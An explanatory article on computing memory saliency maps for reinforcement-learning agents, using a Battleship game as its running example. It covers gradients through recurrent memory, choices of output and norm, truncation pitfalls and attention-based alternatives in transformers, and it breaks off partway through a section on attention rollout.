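# Tracing how memories propagate through reinforcement-learning policies with saliency maps

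## Policies with memory and the question a saliency map answers

A memory saliency map shows, as a picture or sometimes a list of numbers, how strongly one decision by a trained agent depends on each of its earlier observations. The agent is a program trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In many tasks, the agent can't observe everything it needs at the moment it must act. A robot that has turned a corner, for example, can no longer see the door it came through, so it must remember the door's position to go back. In *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023) say that nearly all real-world tasks are of this kind.

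Tasks differ a lot in the demands they make on memory. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained networks with memory on a range of physical control problems. Some required only averaging noisy sensor readings over a short time. Others required retaining information for many steps, and in a simplified water maze the agent also had to learn how to search. The networks learned to solve these problems, so they were evidently storing something useful, but a good score doesn't show which past observations a given decision depends on. A memory saliency map is an attempt to find out.

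### A Battleship agent

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of small video games for studying memory. One of them, Battleship, is a good running example. The agent moves a cursor around a grid one tile at a time, or fires at the tile under the cursor. Every tile starts covered and turns into a HIT or a MISS once the agent fires at it. A hit gives a positive reward, a miss on a new tile gives none, and firing at the same tile again gives a negative reward. At each step the agent receives a colour image of the board (128 by 128 pixels in the smaller size) and picks one of five actions.

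The game comes in two versions with the same rules and rewards. In one, the image shows every marker on the board. In the other, it shows only the marker under the cursor, and all other tiles look covered whether or not the agent has fired at them. In this second version, the agent can always tell whether it has already fired at the tile it is on, but it needs memory to know which other tiles are still worth travelling to and where the last hit was. Without that memory, it wastes moves returning to tiles it has already fired at, and it can run out of moves.

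Wang and colleagues compared networks' scores on the easy board with all markers showing and with them hidden. Out of a possible 1, a network with a memory called a linear recurrent unit (LRU) averaged 0.69 with the markers showing and 0.67 with them hidden. A network with no memory averaged 0.70 and 0.20. Since the two networks score about the same when the markers are showing, most of the gap when they are hidden must come from memory. Having a memory doesn't guarantee a good score, though. A transformer, which uses a window of past steps instead of carrying a summary forward, averaged only 0.20 and 0.13.

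A policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into a choice of action. The observation $o_t$ is what the agent receives at step $t$, in this case the image. A task is fully observable, or a Markov decision process (MDP), if the current observation holds everything needed to act optimally. Battleship with all its markers showing is fully observable even though the ships are hidden in both versions, because earlier images would add nothing about the ships that the markers don't already show. If the current observation lacks some of the needed information, the task is partially observable (a POMDP).

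Many agents use Q values to choose actions. A Q value is the network's estimate of the total discounted future reward after a given action, where a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The Battleship agent has five Q values at each step, one per action, and in the simplest scheme it takes the action with the highest value.

On the hidden board the current image is not enough to estimate these values well, but the full record of images and actions is, because anyone who kept all the old images could redraw the open board from them. That record grows with every step. A memory model is the part of the network that condenses it into a summary of fixed size. In a recurrent memory model the condensing happens one step at a time:

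$$f(h_{t-1},\,x_t) = (h_t,\,\hat{s}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ combines the current observation $o_t$ and the previous action $a_{t-1}$. The recurrent state $h_t$ is carried from one step to the next, and the policy $\pi$ uses the summary $\hat{s}_t$ to choose the action $a_t$. Ideally, $\hat{s}_t$ is as useful to the policy as the open board would have been.

Suppose the agent fires at tile B3 on step 5 and misses. The image on step 6 shows a MISS marker under the cursor, and $f$ incorporates that image into $h_6$. On step 7 the cursor moves away and the marker disappears. Unless the cursor returns to B3, the miss can influence a decision on step 40 only if information about it survives 34 more applications of $f$, each of which mixes in a new image.

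### What a gradient measures

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises a Q value by 0.03, the gradient of that Q value with respect to that pixel is about 3. A network has one gradient for each pair of output and input, and the table of all these gradients is called the Jacobian. A saliency map draws the sizes of the gradients for a chosen output over the input, so the most influential pixels appear brightest.

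The reasoning behind this comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier so simple that its score for a class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The size of each weight then gives the importance of its pixel directly. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$:

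$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The pixels with the largest derivatives need the least change to shift the score the most. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. The computation needs a single backward pass through the network.

The Q values of an agent with memory depend on earlier images as well as the current one, because every earlier image fed into the recurrent state. One can therefore compute the gradient of the Q values on step 40 with respect to the image on step 6, or on any other step, and overlay each gradient on its image. Bright pixels on frame 6 mean that the Q values on step 40 would have shifted if those pixels had been slightly different and every other image and action had stayed as recorded. In the actual game, a different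 image on step 6 might have sent the cursor somewhere else and so changed all the later images. The map leaves out this effect and traces only the influence that passes through the memory.

The natural question about frame 6 is what would have happened if the marker had been a HIT, which would change a handful of pixels by a large amount at once. A gradient instead describes the effect of tiny changes in brightness, most of which produce images the game could never display. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to gradient maps of game-playing agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, and preferred to blur small patches of the image and measure the change in the output.

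### Recoverable, used, relevant

When the agent chooses its next move at step 40, we might want to know three things about the old miss at B3. They are easy to confuse with one another.

The miss at B3 is still recoverable from memory if some procedure, however elaborate, can infer it from $h_{40}$, whether or not the policy ever uses that information. The present decision depends on the miss if the Q values on step 40 would have been different had frame 6 been different. The rules of the game determine whether the decision should depend on the miss, regardless of the network.

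A saliency map shows only what the policy's output depends on at a given step, which can differ from what the policy remembers. Suppose that at step 40 the agent has just scored a hit in the far corner, and its Q values depend entirely on the tiles next to that hit. The map for step 40 is then dark on frame 6, but the recurrent state may still store the miss at B3 from that frame, and the policy may use it at step 60. The dark frame is therefore not evidence that the agent has forgotten the miss.

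The Q values can also depend on a frame whose details can't be recovered from memory. A simple example is a memory that stores only a running count of misses. Each miss raises the count, which changes the Q values, so the map highlights frame 6 and every other frame where a miss appeared. But the count can't show that B3 was one of those misses. Real recurrent states are more complex than a counter, but they also compress many images into one fixed-size vector, so a bright frame is weak evidence that the memory retains that frame's details.

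Decisions on the open board don't need to depend on the past. The board is an MDP, and *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) notes in its summary of the theory that every MDP has an optimal policy that uses no memory. If the current image shows the marker at B3, the policy doesn't need frame 6. Trained networks can still depend on such frames, which Wang and colleagues call value smearing when it affects value estimates. A memory-free network on the hidden board has the opposite problem. It should use the past but can't, so its gradient with respect to every earlier frame is exactly zero.

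On the hidden board, it is much harder to say which frames a policy should rely on. If the cursor passed over B3 again on step 25, that frame showed the same MISS marker as the earlier one, and a policy could reasonably rely on either frame or both. Wang and colleagues concentrate on fully observable games because the correct credit for past frames is known there, whereas in partially observable games it is difficult to tell a mistake from a legitimate use of memory. A map of the hidden game can still be informative, but calling it wrong requires an argument about that particular game.

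### From single images to sequences, and what the maps are for

Simonyan and colleagues drew saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) then applied them to a network that estimates separately how good a situation is and how much better one action is than another, with a map for each estimate. Greydanus and colleagues later made the first extended study of saliency in agents playing Atari games. Their agents had recurrent memory, but their maps covered only the current frame, apart from one short preliminary experiment on the memory vector. Maps across time followed in 2025, when Wang and colleagues first posted their gradient maps over past frames. The same year, *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) condensed gradients over past observations into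 a single number, a weighted average of how many steps back the policy's inputs matter.

The most obvious use of saliency maps is debugging. Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the top of the screen in three Atari games to encode an expert's preferred action. They trained some agents with these hints and a control group with random values in the same place. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the saliency maps showed that the first group relied on the hint pixels. Maps also helped with agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, they showed that several partly trained agents were not tracking the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero rather than a penalty. Each of these maps covered a single frame. An agent could also play well because it remembers some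 accident in an earlier frame, and no map of the current frame could expose that.

Maps across time can also show differences between memory models that scores alone would miss. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained several on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, in a version where the current observation holds nearly everything the agent needs. The average look-back was about 2 steps for a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and about 10 for both a long short-term memory (LSTM) and a Long Expressive Memory (LEM), although all of them scored at least 0.96 out of 1. The gradients show that the LSTM and LEM policies depend on older observations even though the task requires little memory. In such a case, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest simplifying the network or shortening its history. When an agent scores poorly on a partially observable task and its look-back is short,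 they suggest adding memory capacity or training on longer stretches.

Context length is the number of past steps the network can use. Ni and colleagues found that it is one of the design decisions that most affect how well recurrent agents perform, and the earlier implementations they surveyed set it anywhere from 1 step to 2,048. Too short a context cuts off observations that the agent needs, while a long one takes more memory and computation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose measuring the look-back of a trained policy and using it as a first estimate of the context length, then running the policy with its history cut to various lengths to check that its score doesn't drop.

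## Computing the map for a recurrent policy

Suppose we want to know which earlier images the Battleship agent's decision on step 40 depends on. We need the trained network and a recording of one game, but no further training. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let the agent play a game, and save every image, every action and the recurrent state at the start.
2. Run the saved images and actions through the network again from the beginning, using software that keeps track of each operation so that it can differentiate the result. The Q values should match the ones from the original game.
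3. Pick the decision step $n$, in this case 40. It has to come before the game ends, because Q values after the end are meaningless.
4. Differentiate the Q values on step $n$ with respect to every image $o_t$ up to and including $o_n$.
5. Each pixel now has 15 gradients, one for each combination of three colour channels and five actions. Reduce them to a single number.
6. Draw these numbers over the images, as a row of frames.

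Wang and colleagues released code for this, and the POPGym Arcade project page, *POMDP Arcade Environments on the GPU*, shows how to run it. The function `get_saliency_maps` takes the trained model and a few settings (the game, whether to hide information, the type of memory, the random seed and the image size) and returns the gradients along with the images. A second function, `vis_fn`, draws them. The games restart automatically when an episode ends, so a custom recording loop should stop before the new game begins.

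### From an old image to a decision

In step 4, the software has to work out how a small change to an old image would carry forward to the decision. The image $o_t$ changes the recurrent state $h_t$, which changes $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to $h_{n-1}$. The memory model combines $h_{n-1}$ with the current image to produce the summary $\hat{s}_n$, and the rest of the network turns $\hat{s}_n$ into Q values. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the derivatives at each of these links. For any image before the current one,

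$$\frac{\partial Q(\hat{s}_n,a)}{\partial o_t} = \frac{\partial Q(\hat{s}_n,a)}{\partial \hat{s}_n}\,\frac{\partial \hat{s}_n}{\partial h_{n-1}}\left(\frac{\partial h_{n-1}}{\partial h_{n-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial o_t}$$

For frame 6 and a decision on step 40, the bracket holds 33 Jacobians, one for each step from 7 to 39.

These Jacobians are large. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained turn each image into 512 numbers, add 5 more that encode the previous action, and pass the result to a memory with two layers of 512 units each. Within one layer, each Jacobian in the bracket has 512 × 512 entries, or about 260,000. Multiplying 33 such tables together would be slow, but it isn't necessary. Reverse-mode differentiation starts from the output instead. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of one Q value with respect to $h_j$, which is only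 a list of numbers as long as the recurrent state. Then

$$g_{j-1} = g_j\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial o_j} = g_j\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial o_j}$$

The software starts with $g_{n-1}$ and works backwards, computing the gradient for each step's image, so a single backward pass covers every earlier image. Training a recurrent network uses the same calculation, except that it computes gradients for the network's weights rather than for the images.

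How quickly an old image loses its influence depends on the Jacobians in the bracket, and these differ between memory models. One of the simplest in the study by Wang and colleagues is the MinGRU, a stripped-down gated recurrent unit, which updates each entry of its recurrent state by

$$h_t = (1-u_t)\,h_{t-1} + u_t\,c_t$$

The gate $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Both the gate and the new content $c_t$ depend on the current input but not on $h_{t-1}$, so the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ is $1-u_t$. If the image at step 20 sets an entry's gate to 0.75, what that entry held from step 6 keeps only a quarter of its influence. A later image can therefore erase the effect of earlier ones.

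A linear recurrent unit updates its state by $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$, with the same matrix $A$ at every step, so within a layer the influence of an old input fades at a rate that doesn't depend on what the agent has seen since. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues show that if the readout is also linear, with a matrix $R$ turning the recurrent state into the output, the gradient with respect to the observation $k$ steps back is $RA^kB$, whatever the observations were. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study have nonlinear layers before and after the memory, so their maps still vary from game to game.

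### Influence that runs through actions

This calculation keeps the saved images and actions fixed, so the map leaves out any effect that frame 6 had on step 40 by changing the agent's actions in between.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on interpreting game-playing agents, calls influence that runs through the environment "external memory". Its example is an agent that presses a light switch and then sees the light come on. The action caused the new visual input, but no connection inside the network links the two. To trace such effects, the draft proposes training a second network to imitate the game. Game software is usually not differentiable, but a neural network is, so gradients can run backwards through the agent and the imitation game together. The map therefore also depends on how good the imitation is. The draft's imitation game had a plain black background to make it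 easier to learn, but it still sometimes carried on after the agent had reached the coin that should have ended it. The draft has placeholders where its statistics should be, so it is hard to judge how well the method works.

Even a perfect imitation wouldn't be enough for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q value. A tiny change to frame 6 doesn't change the chosen action unless two actions are almost tied, so the gradient through the choice is zero. The gradient has to pass through action probabilities or another smooth substitute instead.

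The previous action is also a source of information. An agent could track its position by remembering its moves. Its decisions would then depend much more on past actions than on past pixels, and a map over images would be misleadingly dim. This is easy to check, because the same backward sweep can return gradients for the five numbers that encode each action.

### Which output to differentiate

The Battleship agent has five Q values, so there are five gradients for each pixel and colour channel. The first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, from 2025, took the absolute value of each and added them up over the actions:

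$$\sum_{a\in A}\left|\nabla_{o_t}Q(\hat{s}_n,a)\right|$$

The current version uses squares instead, with one formula for agents that estimate Q values and another for agents that output action probabilities $\pi$:

$$\sum_{a\in A}\left\|\nabla_{o_t}Q(\hat{s}_n,a)\right\|_2^2 \tag{4Q}$$

$$\sum_{a\in A}\left\|\nabla_{o_t}\pi(a\mid\hat{s}_n)\right\|_2^2 \tag{4π}$$

With continuous actions, the second sum becomes an integral. In all of these formulas, the absolute value or square has to come before the sum over actions. If brightening a pixel raises the Q value of "left" and lowers that of "right" by the same amount, the two gradients cancel when added, even though the pixel matters for the choice between them. The software therefore has to do a separate backward sweep for each action. A single sweep from the sum of the Q values would take less computation but would give the wrong map.

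A different problem with summed Q gradients is that they can be large for a pixel that has no effect on the agent's choice. If all five Q values have a gradient of 2 for one pixel on frame 6, its summed absolute gradient is 10. If another pixel has a gradient of 1 for "left", −1 for "right" and 0 for the other actions, its sum is 2. The first pixel is five times as bright on the map (ten times if the gradients are squared), but changing it shifts all five Q values equally, so only the second pixel can change which action has the highest Q value.

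Such shifts are to be expected in Battleship. Each hit leaves fewer ship tiles to find, so remembering an old hit should lower the agent's estimate of its future reward whatever it does next. To remove them, one can subtract the average over all actions from each Q value:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'\in A}Q(s,a')$$

Wang and colleagues use these mean-centred values when they test how noise in old images affects an agent, but their maps use the ordinary Q values. Switching to mean-centred values requires no extra backward sweeps, because subtracting the average gradient from each action's gradient gives the same result. With squares, the two kinds of influence separate exactly. If $g_a$ is a pixel's gradient for action $a$ and $\bar{g}$ is the average over actions, then

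$$\sum_{a} g_a^2 = \sum_{a}(g_a-\bar{g})^2 + |A|\,\bar{g}^2$$

The first term on the right is the pixel's influence on the agent's preferences between actions, and the second is its influence on the overall level of the Q values. For the first pixel above, the terms are 0 and 20, and for the second pixel they are 2 and 0. Drawing the terms as two maps seems better than drawing only their sum.

Which map to use depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues study whether value estimates depend on irrelevant images, so the ordinary Q values are the right output. But a bright frame on such a map doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently. Mean-centred values are better suited to that question, although they still include preferences between actions the agent was never going to take. If only the final choice matters, one can differentiate the gap between the two highest Q values.

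Another option is to compute a separate map for each action instead of adding the actions up. *Towers of Saliency* (2019) does this for an agent playing Pommerman, a bomb-laying game on a grid. The method changes one tile at a time and records how much the output for each of the six actions changes, which gives one map per action. It doesn't use gradients, but gradient maps can be split by action in the same way. However, five maps for each of 40 frames is a lot to look at.

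Many agents have no Q values and output action probabilities instead. Usually the network first computes a score for each action, called a logit, and then a function called softmax turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities. The gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla \pi_a = \pi_a\Big(\nabla z_a - \sum_{b}\pi_b\nabla z_b\Big)$$

Like mean-centring, the bracket subtracts an average from each action's gradient, but it weights that average by the actions' probabilities. A change that shifts all logits equally therefore cancels. The factor $\pi_a$ in front makes the gradient small for any action that the policy almost never takes.

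However, probabilities barely change when the policy already strongly favors one action. With two actions, the gradient of either probability is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. The same change in the logits then gives a gradient about 25 times smaller, and its square is more than 600 times smaller. A map may therefore be dim only because the policy strongly favored one action, so it is risky to compare the brightness of maps for different decisions.

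Logits don't flatten out in this way. Wang and colleagues used them to map an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), even though formula 4π uses probabilities. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits need mean-centring for the same reason as Q values.

PPO agents also have a value head, an output that estimates total future reward from the current situation without evaluating separate actions. A map of this output shows what the agent's reward predictions depend on, which may differ from what the policy depends on. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the value head often depends on observations from further back than the policy does. They suggest that a gap between the two can help explain unstable training, because PPO uses the value estimates to calculate which actions turned out better than expected. In the PPO agents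 of Wang and colleagues, the policy and the value head are separate networks, each with its own memory, so a map of the value head provides no evidence about what the policy's memory does.

### Which norm to use

After choosing an output, one still has to decide between absolute values and squares. It sounds like a technicality, but it can change the conclusion. A memory with only one number shows why:

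$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t, \qquad y_n = h_n + x_n$$

The memory $h_n$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and adds 10% of the new observation. The output is the sum of the memory and the current observation, so the current observation affects the output both directly and through $h_n$.

This model is simplified, but AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) describes agents whose whole memory is a running average of this form, with an adjustable forgetting factor $\lambda$ in place of 0.9. In one example, a coloured signal at the entrance to a maze tells the agent which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. The derivative of the memory with respect to an observation $k$ steps back is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a corridor of 20 steps, this is about 0.012. The agent can still act on the signal if the rest of its network amplifies this small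 contribution, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the same amplification.

Writing out the output of the one-number memory in terms of observations gives

$$y_n = 1.1\,x_n + 0.09\,x_{n-1} + 0.081\,x_{n-2} + \dots$$

The coefficients are the gradients. The current observation has 1.1, and over a long episode those of all past observations add up to 0.9. The share of the past in the total depends on how we count:

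| | Current observation | All past observations | Share of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 1.1 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Squares | 1.21 | 0.043 | 3.4% |

For the same memory and gradients, the past makes up nearly half of the total by one measure and almost nothing by the other, which squares the gradients. Squaring gives more weight to one large gradient than to many small ones, and here the influence of the past is spread over dozens of small ones.

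Both figures are correct. If every observation can change by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, the output can change by at most $2\varepsilon$, and past observations account for 45% of that. If each observation instead receives independent random noise, past observations account for 3.4% of the variance in the output. The first figure seems more relevant to most questions about memory, because consecutive images in a game are far from independent. On the open Battleship board, the marker at B3 appears in every image from step 6 onwards. Replacing it with a different marker would change all of those images in the same way, and many small effects on the output could add up.

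For pictures, however, Wang and colleagues found that the squared L2 norm (the sum of the squared gradients) gave the clearest images. This makes sense, because squaring turns a contrast of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1 and pushes the faint background towards black. But a diffuse influence of the past also looks like faint background, so squaring can hide it. If we draw the one-number memory in 256 shades of grey, with the current observation in white, the most recent past observation is about 21 shades above black with absolute values and fewer than 2 with squares, which is too faint to see.

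The simplest solution is to use squares for the picture and absolute values to measure how much the past matters in total. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients for one observation. Squaring exaggerates the differences between time steps, and the square root undoes this, so in the one-number example the norm gives 45%, as absolute values do. Wang and colleagues also turn each image's share of the total into a profile over whole episodes, called the recall density.

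Formula 4Q leaves one point open. It adds up the squares over the entire image, which gives one number per frame, whereas the published maps show individual pixels. The obvious way to reconcile them is to sum only over actions and colour channels at each pixel:

$$M_t(i,j) = \sum_{a\in A}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\left(\frac{\partial Q(\hat{s}_n,a)}{\partial o_t(i,j,c)}\right)^2$$

$i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. Adding up $M_t(i,j)$ over all pixels gives formula 4Q again. Software could instead take the largest of the three channels, as Simonyan and colleagues did for image classifiers, or the average. It could also set the brightness scale separately for every frame, which would make a frame with tiny gradients look as bright as one with large gradients. Comparing new maps with published ones therefore requires checking how `get_saliency_maps` and `vis_fn` combine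 the channels and scale the brightness. The published maps aren't all comparable with each other either. In the appendix by Wang and colleagues, a map of the game Battleship uses the L2 norm, while a map of the game Navigator uses the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values. The Battleship map may look more sharply focused just because of the norm.

### Cost and truncation

A map for a short game takes little memory. An image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colours has 49,152 numbers, so the gradients for 41 images and five actions come to about 10 million numbers, or 40 megabytes. Storing the network's intermediate results, which the backward sweep needs, takes more. The first layer of the image encoder in the networks of Wang and colleagues produces about a quarter of a million numbers per image. For 1,000 steps, that layer alone takes about a gigabyte, and episodes of their Breakout game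 can last thousands of steps.

The software can get around this without changing the result. Because the encoder processes each image separately, the software can first run the gradients back only as far as the 512 numbers that the encoder produced for each image. It can then run them back through the encoder one image at a time, recomputing the intermediate results as it goes.

Mapping every decision in an episode takes more computation than mapping one. The formula from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues uses the gradient of each output at each step with respect to all earlier observations, and a backward sweep starts from a single number. An episode of 100 steps with five outputs per step therefore requires 500 sweeps, although they say that their measure takes little computation and one reverse-mode pass. Software can run many of the sweeps in parallel, and the computation is manageable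 for the small control tasks in their experiments, where an observation is a short list of numbers. With images, it may be better to map a sample of decisions.

Cutting the sweep off after a fixed number of steps saves memory, but it sets the gradient for every older image to exactly zero, whatever that image's real influence. In the one-number example, a cut-off of 10 steps lowers the past's share, measured by absolute values, from 45% to 35%, so a published map or percentage should include the cut-off used.

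The cut can also happen by accident. Much existing code for saliency maps deals only with the current frame and does not need to preserve the path to earlier ones. The gradient code that Greydanus and colleagues released with their study of Atari agents runs the network one step at a time, with the stored recurrent state as a fixed input. xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that reproduces part of their work, detaches the recurrent state at every step while recording the game, so the software treats it as a constant from then on. This does no harm in the tutorial, which makes its maps by altering the image rather than by computing gradients. But someone who reused the recording loop to compute a gradient map across time would get a black map for every past frame, and might conclude that the agent ignores its memory.

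Gradients that are exactly zero on every past frame are suspicious, because a working recurrent memory almost always gives small but nonzero gradients. To check, one can replace an old frame with a very different one and run the saved game through the network again. If the Q values change but the gradient for that frame is zero, the code is probably blocking the gradient from reaching it.

Gradients can't be computed if the policy contains steps that the software can't differentiate or if its weights aren't available. For these cases, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest training a small LEM network on the same task and computing the gradients on that instead. They report that the substitute's look-back grows when the task requires remembering further back. The substitute's look-back may be evidence about the task, but it is weak evidence about the original policy, because two policies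 can score about equally well and still have very different look-backs, as their CartPole results show.

### Skip connections

The networks of Wang and colleagues include a skip connection that lets the current input bypass the memory, so that the policy can ignore its memory in games where the current image is sufficient. Some memory models also have their own bypass. State-space models, the family that includes the linear recurrent unit, compute their output as $\hat{s}_t = Ch_t + Dx_t$, where the term $Dx_t$ doesn't go through the recurrent state.

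A skip connection carries only the current image, so it adds nothing to the gradients of past images, but it does change their share of the total. In the one-number example, the term $x_n$ in the output is a skip connection. Removing it makes the output just $h_n$ and leaves the memory unchanged, but the gradient of the current observation falls from 1.1 to 0.1, and the share of the past by absolute values rises from 45% to 90%. So if only one of two networks has a skip connection, a difference in the share of the past needn't mean that they use their memories differently. Comparing the raw gradients of past images avoids this problem, provided that the outputs of the two networks are on the same scale.

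The two routes can also cancel each other out. If the output were $h_n - 0.1x_n$, the current observation would have a gradient of 0.1 through the memory and −0.1 through the skip connection, and its frame would be black even though both routes carry information about it. To separate them, one can treat the skip connection as a constant and recompute the current frame's gradient. This gives the gradient through the memory, and subtracting it from the original gradient gives the gradient through the skip connection.

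## Computing the map for transformers and external memories

Unlike a recurrent policy, a transformer keeps a separate vector for each past step and can go straight back to any step in its window. It does this with attention heads. On step 40, a head computes a vector called a query from the current step and compares it with a vector called a key from every step so far. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then takes a third vector from each step, the value, multiplies it by that step's weight and adds everything up. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the result as

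$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of position $j$ multiplied by the head's output matrix. The miss at B3 reaches the decision on step 40 through one weighted sum instead of 34 updates of a recurrent state.

The attention weights resemble a memory map because the network already computes a weight for each past frame, and the weights add up to 1. However, a weight of 0.7 on frame 6 does not necessarily mean that 70% of what the head collects comes from that frame.

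### What the weights leave out

Suppose a head outputs a single number. It puts a weight of 0.7 on frame 6, which has a value of 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 on frame 20, which has a value of 1.0.

| | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 19% |
| Frame 20 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 81% |

Frame 6 has more than twice the weight, but frame 20 supplies about four fifths of the output.

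This happens in trained networks. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the language model BERT. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large attention weights, but its value vectors were so short that it contributed little. The larger the weight on this marker, the shorter its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). One explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when no position is useful to it, and weight on a position with a short value vector has little effect. A Battleship agent could use the first frame this way, since the board is always covered at the start and the frame contains no information about the ships. An attention map would then highlight that frame in every game.

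Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues propose, solves this problem but leaves others. The bias $b^V$ is the same at every position, so part of each value vector has nothing to do with the observation. The value vector can also point in a direction that the later layers ignore. And an observation influences the weights as well as the values. Let $s_j$ be the score that position $j$ gets before the softmax. If the query stays fixed, the derivative of the head's output is

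$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j\left[\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial x_j} + \big(f(x_j)-y\big)\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

The part with $f(x_j)-y$ is the effect of shifting weight towards or away from observation $j$. In the example, the output $y$ is 0.37. It changes at a rate of 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.37) = −0.189 as the score of frame 6 rises, and at a rate of 0.3 × (1.0 − 0.37) = 0.189 as the score of frame 20 rises. The output is therefore equally sensitive to the two scores, which is not apparent from either the 70/30 or the 19/81 split.

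### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing have argued over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained LSTMs with an attention layer on several tasks, mostly text classification, and compared how attention weights and gradients ranked the words in each input. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average score was about 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65 on both. A likely reason is that an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it, so the attention weight at that position doesn't reflect that word alone.

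Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed these gradients, which removes the part with $f(x_j)-y$ from the formula above. This doesn't seem to explain the poor agreement, because the agreement was just as weak when they deleted words one at a time and ran the network again, which lets the weights change.

In a second set of experiments, they put different attention weights into the trained networks. For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

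Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the trained network would never have produced those other weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text. An average review has 179 words and the network predicts only one number, so many combinations of weights can be expected to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to use different weights, which ended up closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's. They also tested the weights in a simple classifier that looks at each word on its own. For detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.75, the altered weights 0.50 and equal weights 0.40. A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022),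 tried to extend the search for alternative weights to question answering and inference, but the method didn't work on those tasks.

This dispute is mostly about whether a different set of weights would explain the output equally well. For memory maps, the comparison with gradients and deletions matters more, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the original paper convincing. Gradients and deletions directly measure how strongly an output depends on each input, so if attention weights often disagree with them, the weights are a poor substitute. But all these networks were text models with a single attention layer, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller in a transformer policy.

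In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On one news dataset, the F1 score was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. If a network does just as well without learned weights, studying them is of little use. The same test would be easy to run on game-playing agents. An agent on the open Battleship board might well do as well with equal weights, since the current image is enough there.

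### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

A transformer has several layers, and after the first one, the vector at position 20 no longer describes only frame 20. Suppose that in the first layer, position 20 puts a weight of 0.8 on frame 6 and 0.2 on itself. In the second layer, position 40 puts 0.9 on position 20 and 0.1 on itself. Position 40 therefore gives position 6 zero weight in the second layer, although much of the information it collects from position 20 may have come from frame 6.

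Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so rollout assumes that half of each vector comes from attention and half stays where it was. If $W_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, then

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

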